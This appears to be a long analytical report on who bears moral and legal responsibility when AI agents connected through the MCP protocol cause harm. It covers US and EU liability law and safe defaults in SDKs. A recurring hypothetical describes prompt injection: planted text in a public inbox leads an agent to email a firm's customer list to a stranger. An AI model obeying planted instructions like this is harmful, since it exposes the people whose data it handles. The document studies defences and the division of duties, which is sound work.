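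The principle can also fail to prevent an accident that either of two parties could have prevented, as Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) show in *Least-Cost Avoidance*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server's builder and a host's builder could each prevent a $1,000 leak by spending $400. Neither knows the other's costs, so each sees an even chance that the other will prevent the leak and, if it happens, an even chance of having to pay for it. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $250, which is less than $400, so neither builder acts and the leak happens. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that a rule set in advance, with a fine for breaking it even if no accident follows, can work better than deciding afterwards who should have acted. A specification carries no fines, but it can at least state which builder is responsible for preventing the leak.

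The remaining basis for assigning duties is benefit, which is a better guide to who should pay for prevention than to who should carry it out. A company that sells an AI application gains from every new tool that works with it, so it seems fair for the company to pay some of the cost of making those connections safe. But a volunteer who earns nothing from a library that thousands of companies use may be the only person who understands it well enough to repair it.

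Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to how much each party contributes to the risk, what it knows, what it controls and how well it can prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. That seems reasonable for a bank, which can employ people to test what it buys. A firm with a dozen staff can decide which services to connect, but it can't realistically audit an SDK, so more of the checking has to happen before the product reaches it.

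### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, describes four levels of the problem. Companies spread decisions among many staff, different teams write different modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code.

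The customer list leak involved at least eight parties besides the attacker: the company that trained the model, the host's maker, the SDK's maintainers, the makers of the three services, the firm, and the employee who set up the agent. Each can truthfully say that the leak also depended on the others. If each concludes that someone else should have acted, nobody will prevent the next leak.

Some evidence suggests that developers do think this way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus suggesting that engineers take responsibility only for the components they directly control. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), the developers interviewed wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard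 to trace a failure or find anyone able to fix it. These findings are about AI developers in general, not people who write standards, but several companies answered OX Security in much the same way.

*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic, listing nine conditions under which it says nobody can achieve accountability for AI. Cooper and colleagues think tracing harm through reused components is a solvable technical problem. They seem at least partly right about agent protocols, since a good log of tool calls would show how data travelled from the records service to the attacker, though not who should have stopped it.

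Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggests describing the failure more narrowly. We may be unable to name one person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but still be able to name those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no one person caused the firm's leak, but somebody connected a public inbox to an agent that could email customer records. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. A manager can be responsible without having foreseen exactly which precaution a drilling team would skip, because competent managers know that teams sometimes skip them.

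Even then, the damage may be out of proportion to what any individual did wrong. Thompson therefore recommends investigating past failures mainly to find weaknesses in how an organisation works, and then naming people to watch for those weaknesses and correct them. If they neglect this job, it will be clear who is responsible. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately avoiding individual blame, which left its recommendations only loosely connected to the failures it found.

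The firm could follow this advice by naming one employee to review each new service together with everything already connected. The standard's maintainers could name a group to handle reports of dangerous combinations, which no single product maker can fix. Thompson admits it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but these people would have clearly defined jobs.

The model's tendency to follow planted text helped cause the leak, but people who knew about this tendency chose what the model could read and send, and they can be asked to explain those choices. When an AI agent is involved, people may be tempted to blame the model instead. According to Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which plays a part in a shooting but intends nothing.

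People also excuse some failures as inevitable bugs. Cooper and colleagues note that an error that once seemed unavoidable may look negligent after better tools arrive. Miller gives a parallel from athletics, where officials used to judge close races by eye but had to use photo-finish cameras soon after they became available. If an SDK could automatically detect changes to a tool's description, builders would find it harder to excuse leaving out that check.

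### What a safe default can do

Suppose 10,000 builders each have to write the same safety check, and each has a 95% chance of getting it right. On average, 500 products will be exposed. Now suppose the SDK's maintainers include the check and turn it on by default, and 2% of builders switch it off. At most 200 products will be exposed, and probably fewer, since some of those builders will have added another check or have nothing to protect.

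The default also saves effort. If 10,000 builders each spend three hours writing the check, the total is 30,000 hours. The maintainers could write and test one version in 300 hours, saving 99% of that time. The duty to provide this check belongs to the maintainers on grounds of both effort and control.

These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. The default would do worse if more than 5% of builders switched it off and left their products exposed, which might happen if it broke ordinary installations. It could also do worse if the builders who switched it off had the most sensitive products. Total harm would rise if a break-in at one of those 200 products caused more than two and a half times the average harm.

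A mistake in the default would be more serious because it could expose all 10,000 products, whereas a mistake in a builder's own check affects only one. If *q* is the chance of a mistake in the default, the expected number of exposed products is 10,000*q* + 200(1 − *q*), which is more than 500 when *q* is above about 3.1%. The maintainers therefore have to test their version much more carefully than a single builder would. But they can correct a shared mistake with one update, if builders install it.

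Nobody has measured these rates for MCP, but the maintainers could estimate them by auditing products before and after they change a default.

### Objections to giving standard writers more duties

Critics of such duties say that a standard's writers can't foresee how people will use it, which is a fair defence when the standard is new but a weaker one as reports accumulate, as they did for decades with the Luer connector. The defence is also weaker for common kinds of mistake than for particular accidents, for the reason Thompson gives about managers. The writers' main duty is therefore to keep watching what happens and revise the text, which requires much less foresight.

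Strict rules may also drive builders to a looser standard. Suppose that 625 of the 10,000 builders reject the new default and write their own connectors, half of which have no check. That adds about 312 exposed products. The 2% of the remaining 9,375 builders who switch the default off bring the total back to 500, so the default has achieved nothing. This is a strong argument against banning a whole class of useful tools, but a weak one against a default that a developer can change with one line of code, especially when leaving the standard means losing access to the tools that support it.

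A required safeguard may also give false comfort. The MIT programmers lost files because they trusted their network's error checks. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, some people who build MCP servers make a similar mistake. They assume that the model will use their tools safely, so they give the tools too much power, for example by letting the model run any database command when a few prepared ones would do. But a safeguard can make people less careful and still be worthwhile. If it prevents 80 of 100 leaks a year but makes builders careless enough to cause 15 new ones, there are 35 leaks instead of 100. Warnings about what the safeguard doesn't cover are best placed in the SDK's settings and messages, where builders will see them.

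A harder concern to answer is that control over safety becomes control over the market. Under a certificate scheme like the one Maloyan and Namiot propose, a few large companies would decide which servers others should trust. They could delay a competitor's certificate and give caution as the reason. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, who favour rules set in advance, acknowledge that they leave aside the risk of private interests capturing the regulator.

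Builders can meet some safeguards without anyone's permission. With a public test, for example, any builder could show that a client asks for approval again when a tool's description changes. Certificates and registry listings depend on someone's decision, so they need published criteria, a right of appeal and preferably more than one issuer. When a test and a certificate would protect people equally well, the standard's writers should choose the test.

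### Duties for each kind of unsafe standard

The right division of work depends on whether the standard is unsafe by requirement, by permission or in combination.

| Party | Unsafe by requirement | Unsafe by permission | Unsafe in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard's writers | Change the rule and warn people about the old version | Make the safeguard a MUST and publish a test for it | Define labels and limits that keep risky parts separate |
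| Maintainers of reference code | Release safe behaviour, even before the text changes | Turn the safeguard on by default and make switching it off a visible step | Carry the labels from one part to another |
| Product makers | Depart from the rule and say so, or withdraw the product | Include the safeguard even if it is optional | State what the product can read and send; in a host, enforce the limits |
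| Registries | Mark or remove affected versions | Test for the safeguard before listing a product | Show each product's powers in a standard form |
| Deployers | Stop using the product or isolate it until a repair arrives | Check that the safeguard is on | Review each new connection together with the existing ones |
| Users | Install updates | Leave the safeguard on | Refuse requests to send data to recipients they don't recognise |

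When a standard requires something unsafe, its writers have the heaviest duty, because everyone else has to break the standard to be safe. Product makers still have the choice to break it, as the makers of Windows and iOS did with the Wi-Fi standard.

When a standard is unsafe by permission, the maintainers of the reference code can often do the most, for the reasons given in the default calculation. Product makers still have a duty, because they can adopt an optional safeguard before anyone changes the standard's text. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organisations building servers sign their code and list its components, and that organisations deploying those servers check the signatures and lists before installation. Registries could also check the signatures, which would help catch altered copies but wouldn't show that the original code was safe.

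Deployers have more to do when the danger comes from a combination of services, since they choose what to connect. To choose well, they need information from everyone above them in the table. It's unfair to put all the blame on a deployer for connecting a service that accepts text from strangers if the deployer had no way to tell that it did.

Users have the lightest duties throughout, because they control little and often can't see what they are allowing when they click. A user who installs software on their own home server is also its deployer and has a deployer's duties too.

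### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent asks an employee for permission to send the full customer list to an unfamiliar address. The prompt names the list, shows the address and warns that the instruction to send it came from outside the company. The employee is in a hurry and clicks "allow". The standard may be safe and the product well designed, and the employee deserves much of the blame.

An older rule in American product law would go further, since people who deliberately met a known risk traditionally had to bear the loss themselves, according to the Cato Institute's *products liability gathering storm*. But that rule covered people who endangered themselves, and the employee endangered customers. The firm could have required a second person to approve any bulk transfer of records. The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests that organisations keep confirmation prompts on through settings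 that ordinary staff can't change. An employee who switched off all prompts six months earlier is a different case, because they never saw this warning and didn't knowingly override it.

The next case is reference code that nobody maintains. Suppose a volunteer wrote a library that 3,000 products use, then took another job, and a year later someone finds a serious flaw. The volunteer doesn't owe strangers unpaid work for life, but still controls the library's official page, and so should announce clearly that maintenance has ended and hand over the page if a suitable person offers to take it on. A company that published the library to promote its own standard owes more, because it gained from the adoption and can afford a repair or a long transition.

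Product makers have to take responsibility for the code they ship, whoever wrote it. That code may be hard to replace. Miller quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who observed that old code looks messy partly because it contains years of fixes for problems its current owners have forgotten. Rewriting it in a hurry could bring those problems back. The companies that depend on the library would probably do better to share the cost of a new maintainer. Deployers should know where they use the library. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping an inventory of servers, with an owner for each, and removing outdated ones.

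In the last case, someone uses a standard in a way its writers excluded. Suppose a standard for home lighting allows messages to arrive up to 30 seconds late, and its writers prohibit using it where a delay could injure someone. A hospital uses it for patient alarms, and a patient dies during a delay. The hospital is mainly to blame because it knew the setting and ignored a clear limit. The standard can still be safe for home lighting.

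Cooper and colleagues point out that it can be hard to separate a component maker's duty to state the component's proper limits from a user's duty to check that it is suitable. Here the specification did state the limit, but the hospital's engineers may have used an SDK that left it out. The SDK's maintainers should have repeated the warning, and the company selling the alarms should have read the specification.

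The writers' duties also depend on how common the excluded use becomes. If two hospitals out of 1,000 adopters ignore the exclusion, the writers can reasonably leave the standard unchanged and contact the hospitals. If 400 do, alarms have become an ordinary use of the standard, and repeating the exclusion is unlikely to protect many patients. The writers should publish a version with guaranteed delivery times, or have the SDK block devices that identify themselves as medical.

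## What the law asks of each party

A court has to decide who pays for a patient's death, regardless of who has a moral duty to prevent the next one. No court seems to have ruled yet on harm caused through an agent protocol. The closest American precedents concern books, flight charts, blood and plumbing. The European Union has two recent laws that cover software directly, and one of them takes effect in December 2026.

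### Whether a text can be a defective product

American courts can make the seller of a defective product pay for injuries even if the seller was careful. This rule, called strict liability, applies only to products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts sued the publisher of a reference book after they relied on it to choose wild mushrooms to eat and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied California law and held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The judges feared that strict liability would discourage people from writing about anything risky. They also refused to make an exception for how-to books, because they saw no clear way to separate these from other books.

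The enthusiasts' best comparison was with the charts that pilots use to approach an airport in poor visibility. Several courts had ruled that charts made by Jeppesen, a specialist publisher, were products. One ruling followed a crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board, according to Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*. Jeppesen had turned a page of accurate government data into a picture that pilots could read quickly, but the picture was misleading. The chart at issue in the California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985) left out the highest ground near the landing site.

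The Ninth Circuit accepted these rulings and compared a chart to a compass. A compass that leads someone over a cliff is a defective product, even though the compass doesn't injure them directly. The court considered the mushroom book more like a book about how to use a compass. The judges added that software might also resemble a compass when it doesn't work as intended, though they didn't have to decide that.

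Like the chart, a specification is a technical tool, and a wrong number in it can go straight into builders' products. But a programmer normally reads the text and then writes separate code, so another person's judgment comes between the text and the harm, as with the mushroom book. A court would probably treat most of a specification like the book, but might take a different view of a machine-readable file that software loads directly. An SDK is more likely to count as a product, although American courts haven't settled when software does.

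The chart cases also matter to companies that follow a standard. *Exploitation of Intellectual Property by Electronic Chartmakers* describes *Brocklesby*, a 1985 case about a crash in Alaska that killed six crew members. Jeppesen argued that its chart accurately showed the government's landing procedure, but the court upheld a verdict against the company. By the same reasoning, a product maker couldn't escape liability just by showing that it had followed a faulty specification.

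### When writing a standard creates a duty

People harmed by following a text can also sue for negligence. They have to prove that the defendant was careless and owed them a duty of care. The judges in *Winter* rejected a negligence claim too, but the defendant was a publisher that had neither written nor edited the book. The ruling therefore gives less protection to the people who write a standard.

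In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against the association that wrote the blood-banking industry's standards. William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984, when blood banks had no direct test for the virus. They could have used a hepatitis B antibody test, which some experts thought would exclude 60–80% of high-risk donors, but the association didn't recommend it. Although the association never handled the blood, a jury found it 30% liable, or $405,000 of the $1.35 million in damages.

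The judges gave several reasons for finding a duty. The association had invited hospitals and patients to rely on it, for example by assuring the public that blood banks were taking every precaution. It inspected and accredited its members each year, and New Jersey accepted its inspections in place of the state's own. Two officials at the blood bank that supplied Snyder testified that they would have used the test if the association had recommended it. The danger was also foreseeable by 1984, though the evidence wasn't conclusive. The association argued that liability would stifle debate on uncertain medical questions, but the majority gave more weight to the risk to patients. One dissenting judge would have held the association liable only for acting in bad faith, because it did much of a regulator's work.

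In *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks*, a California court reached the opposite result about the same association's conduct in the same period. The plaintiff's main obstacle was foreseeability, as the law firm Reed Smith (2000) explains. The court also concluded that the association would not have breached a duty even if it had owed one.

Another California decision, the Court of Appeal's *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group, Inc.* (1994), did find a duty. The defendant, an association of plumbing officials, wrote a model code that nearly all public authorities had adopted. It also inspected factories and licensed a mark, and building inspectors wouldn't approve pipe without the mark. In March 1985 the association found that one manufacturer was using reprocessed plastic, which its standards prohibited. In May it suspended the mark on some of the pipe for 30 days,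 but renewed the manufacturer's listing the same month. That summer a plumber bought the manufacturer's pipe for a 384-unit apartment complex, where the owners say it soon deteriorated.

The court held that an association that undertakes to inspect pipe must do so with reasonable care. This duty came from the inspections and the power to withdraw the mark, not from writing the code. The judges assumed for the appeal that the association had been careless, without deciding whether it had, and sent the case back.

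Courts have been more reluctant to find a duty when an association only publishes standards. The Ninth Circuit cites *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises*, a 1985 New York decision that an industry association was not liable for injuries from products made to its published standards. But in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990), the Alabama Supreme Court held that a trade association owed a duty to a man injured while diving into a pool, because it had chosen to write standards for pools like that one.

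MCP's maintainers resemble the association in *Beasock* more than the plumbing officials' association. They publish a specification, code and tests, but a builder doesn't need their approval to release a server. Many builders rely on the SDKs without reading the specification, which is a stronger argument against the maintainers. If the foundation that hosts MCP began inspecting servers and awarding a mark, its legal position would be much closer to that of the plumbing officials' association.

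This gives a standards body an awkward incentive to check less in order to reduce its legal risk. The plumbing officials warned that liability would force them to stop certifying products. The court was not persuaded, because the officials offered no financial evidence, could recover the cost through manufacturers' fees, and were required only to inspect carefully, not to guarantee every pipe. The argument is stronger for a project that charges no fees. Such a project could limit its risk by publishing tests that builders run themselves and stating clearly that a pass is not an endorsement.

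### Makers of sound parts

The ticket, records and email services in the firm's example all worked as designed, and American law generally protects the makers of sound parts. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, set out the rule in 1998. A part's maker is liable for harm if the part is defective. If the part is sound, the maker is liable only if it substantially participates in integrating the part into a product, and the integration makes that product defective and causes the harm. The maker of a defective part can be liable even after the part is built into something larger. In *Jimenez v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court allowed strict liability claims over defective windows that builders had installed in houses.

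The rule protects the email service's maker if it sells the same service to 5,000 companies and never learns what else they connect. But if its engineers spend a month designing the firm's agent and decide to link the agent to the public inbox, the maker has probably taken a substantial part in the integration. It is less clear how the rule applies to the standard's writers, because they designed how parts connect but didn't choose any particular set of connections.

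*Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) was a US Supreme Court maritime case about ship equipment that needed asbestos parts from other companies. The court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, it has reason to know the combined product will be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. Even if courts extended this rule to software, it might not cover the firm's email service, which works without a public inbox or a customer database.

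### Supplying a tool that others misuse

Copyright law has its own test for when the supplier of a useful tool shares responsibility for its misuse. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces it to a 1984 case about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Universal and Disney argued that Sony was responsible for viewers who copied their programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four, because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

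In *Grokster* (2005), the justices looked at the suppliers' intent. Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software and had courted former users of Napster, a service that closed after losing in court. The justices held that a company that promotes infringement can be liable even if its product has lawful uses. They treated the companies' failure to develop filters as further evidence of intent, but noted that a missing filter wouldn't be enough by itself.

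The Court narrowed the test again on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. It ruled unanimously for Cox, an internet provider that had faced a $1 billion verdict over its customers' file sharing. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe does not make it liable. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) report that Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had limited liability unnecessarily.

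The idea of a service tailored to infringement resembles Miller's test for embodied values, which looks for features with no other reasonable justification. MCP would easily pass both tests, because it has many lawful uses and nobody designed it to steal data. But both tests are about purpose, so *Cox* is little help in answering a complaint about unintended harm.

### Products and information in European law

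The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

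The recitals to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding rules, state that software is a product even when customers use it as an online service, but that information, such as e-books or "the mere source code of software", is not. A specification is almost certainly information in this sense, so European law treats it much as the Ninth Circuit treated the mushroom book.

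The directive comes close to recognising that products can be dangerous in combination. When assessing a product, a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it, including by connecting them. The recitals add that foreseeable use includes mistakes by inattentive users, and that warnings don't make a defective product safe. The maker of a host therefore couldn't rely entirely on a consent prompt that tired employees click through.

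Manufacturers are also liable for defective components that they integrate or allow others to integrate. Making a connection technically possible doesn't by itself count as allowing integration. The manufacturer of a host that can connect to any MCP server is therefore not liable for every server's defects, but the host may itself be defective if it handles foreseeable servers badly.

Under the directive, a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists. American courts often ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design, a test closer to comparing a standard with a feasible alternative. The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if a legal requirement caused the defect. MCP's absolute requirements aren't law, so a builder whose product was hazardous because it conformed to them would not have this defence.

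The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. For free SDKs, this division of liability is close to what Anthropic told OX Security about developers' responsibilities. But a free licence alone does not qualify software for the exclusion, so a court might have to decide whether a company that publishes a free SDK to help sell its AI service is acting commercially.

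### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make products secure before anyone is hurt. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* dates the Act's duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents from 11 September 2026, and its remaining provisions from 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. The Act covers software that customers download, but generally not software they only use remotely. A commercial MCP server could therefore fall under both the Act and the liability directive if it runs locally, but only under the directive if it runs remotely.

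Manufacturers must do due diligence on the open-source components they use, but they aren't responsible for each component's own compliance. The two laws also reinforce each other, because a court will presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

The Act places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* covers legal persons, other than manufacturers, that provide sustained and systematic support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensure those products' viability. Stewards must document a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain problems, but they don't face the Act's fines.

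A foundation hosting an agent protocol would probably count as a steward because of its software. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* interprets the definition as covering the main open-source foundations, including the Linux Foundation. As the Agentic AI Foundation's parent, the Linux Foundation may therefore be the legal steward of MCP's SDKs. It doesn't control their technical direction, but the definition depends on support. A foundation that hosted only a specification probably wouldn't qualify, because a text isn't a software product.

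Companies that help such projects can't be sure what the law requires of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that provide only incidental support.

### One leak under both systems

Suppose the small firm's leak happens in 2028, once in California and once in an EU country, and involves products first sold that year. The agent emails 4,000 customers' details to a stranger, who publishes them and can't be traced. One customer has moved to escape a violent former partner, who finds her new address on the list and attacks her. The other 3,999 suffer worry and inconvenience.

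Product liability law would do little for the 3,999 customers, who have fewer options than the injured customer. In the European Union, data leaks and privacy infringements do not trigger product liability by themselves, although medically recognised psychological injury counts as harm. These customers could instead claim against the firm under EU data protection law, which covers distress as well as financial loss. In California, they would probably need to rely on negligence or privacy law, because courts usually reject product liability claims for purely financial losses.

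| Party | Her claim in California | Her claim in the EU | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard's writers | Strict liability is unlikely. Negligence is possible but hard to prove without inspections or control. | The specification is information, so the directive doesn't apply. | Machine-readable parts of a specification |
| SDK's maintainers and the foundation | A sound part protects its maker, and free software may not count as a product. | The directive excludes non-commercial software. A steward's duties don't include paying victims. | Whether MCP's SDKs are non-commercial and who their steward is |
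| Host's maker | She could argue that a safer design was feasible. | The maker is liable without fault if the host is defective, including because of its SDK. | Whether weak protection against prompt injection is a defect |
| Model's maker | She could argue that the model was a defective part. | The maker is liable if the model is a defective component. | How safe the public can expect a model to be |
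| Makers of the three services | The rule on sound parts probably protects them. | They are liable only if their own services are defective. | Whether a service is defective because of foreseeable combinations |
| The firm | She could sue for negligence over how it connected the services. | She could use data protection law and national negligence law. | Whether the firm is also a manufacturer |
| Employee who set up the agent | The firm would usually pay for an employee's carelessness. | National law decides, and employers usually pay. | How much care an employee must take with an agent |

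She would probably concentrate on the host's maker, since it could have limited what the agent did after reading a stranger's text. In the EU, the maker couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the stranger who exploited the defect. In both places it could argue that an assault was too remote a consequence of a leaked email, which may be its best defence.

The makers of the host and the model might also argue that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. This defence should fail, because the directive excuses defects that nobody could have discovered while the product was in the manufacturer's control, not known defects that nobody can fully fix. Prompt injection was well known long before 2028.

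The firm may face more liability than it expects. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, but it isn't clear from the directive whether connecting a host to three services counts as developing an agent or only as adjusting somebody else's product. If it counts as development, the firm could be liable to the injured customer without proof of carelessness, even though it wrote no code. Otherwise, she would have to sue the firm on other grounds.

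Suppose a court in the EU awards an injured customer €300,000 because of a defective component that the host's maker bought from a five-person software company. She can collect the full amount from either company. If the host's maker pays, it can normally seek the money from the software company unless it waived that right in their contract. The directive allows this waiver to protect small software firms, and the waiver doesn't reduce what the customer receives.

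In California, her claim against the standard's writers would be stronger if they had received reports of similar leaks and left the standard unchanged. The blood banks' association lost in New Jersey partly because the danger was foreseeable before the science was settled. But *Beasock* would support the writers if they replied that they never inspected the firm's products or controlled what it connected.
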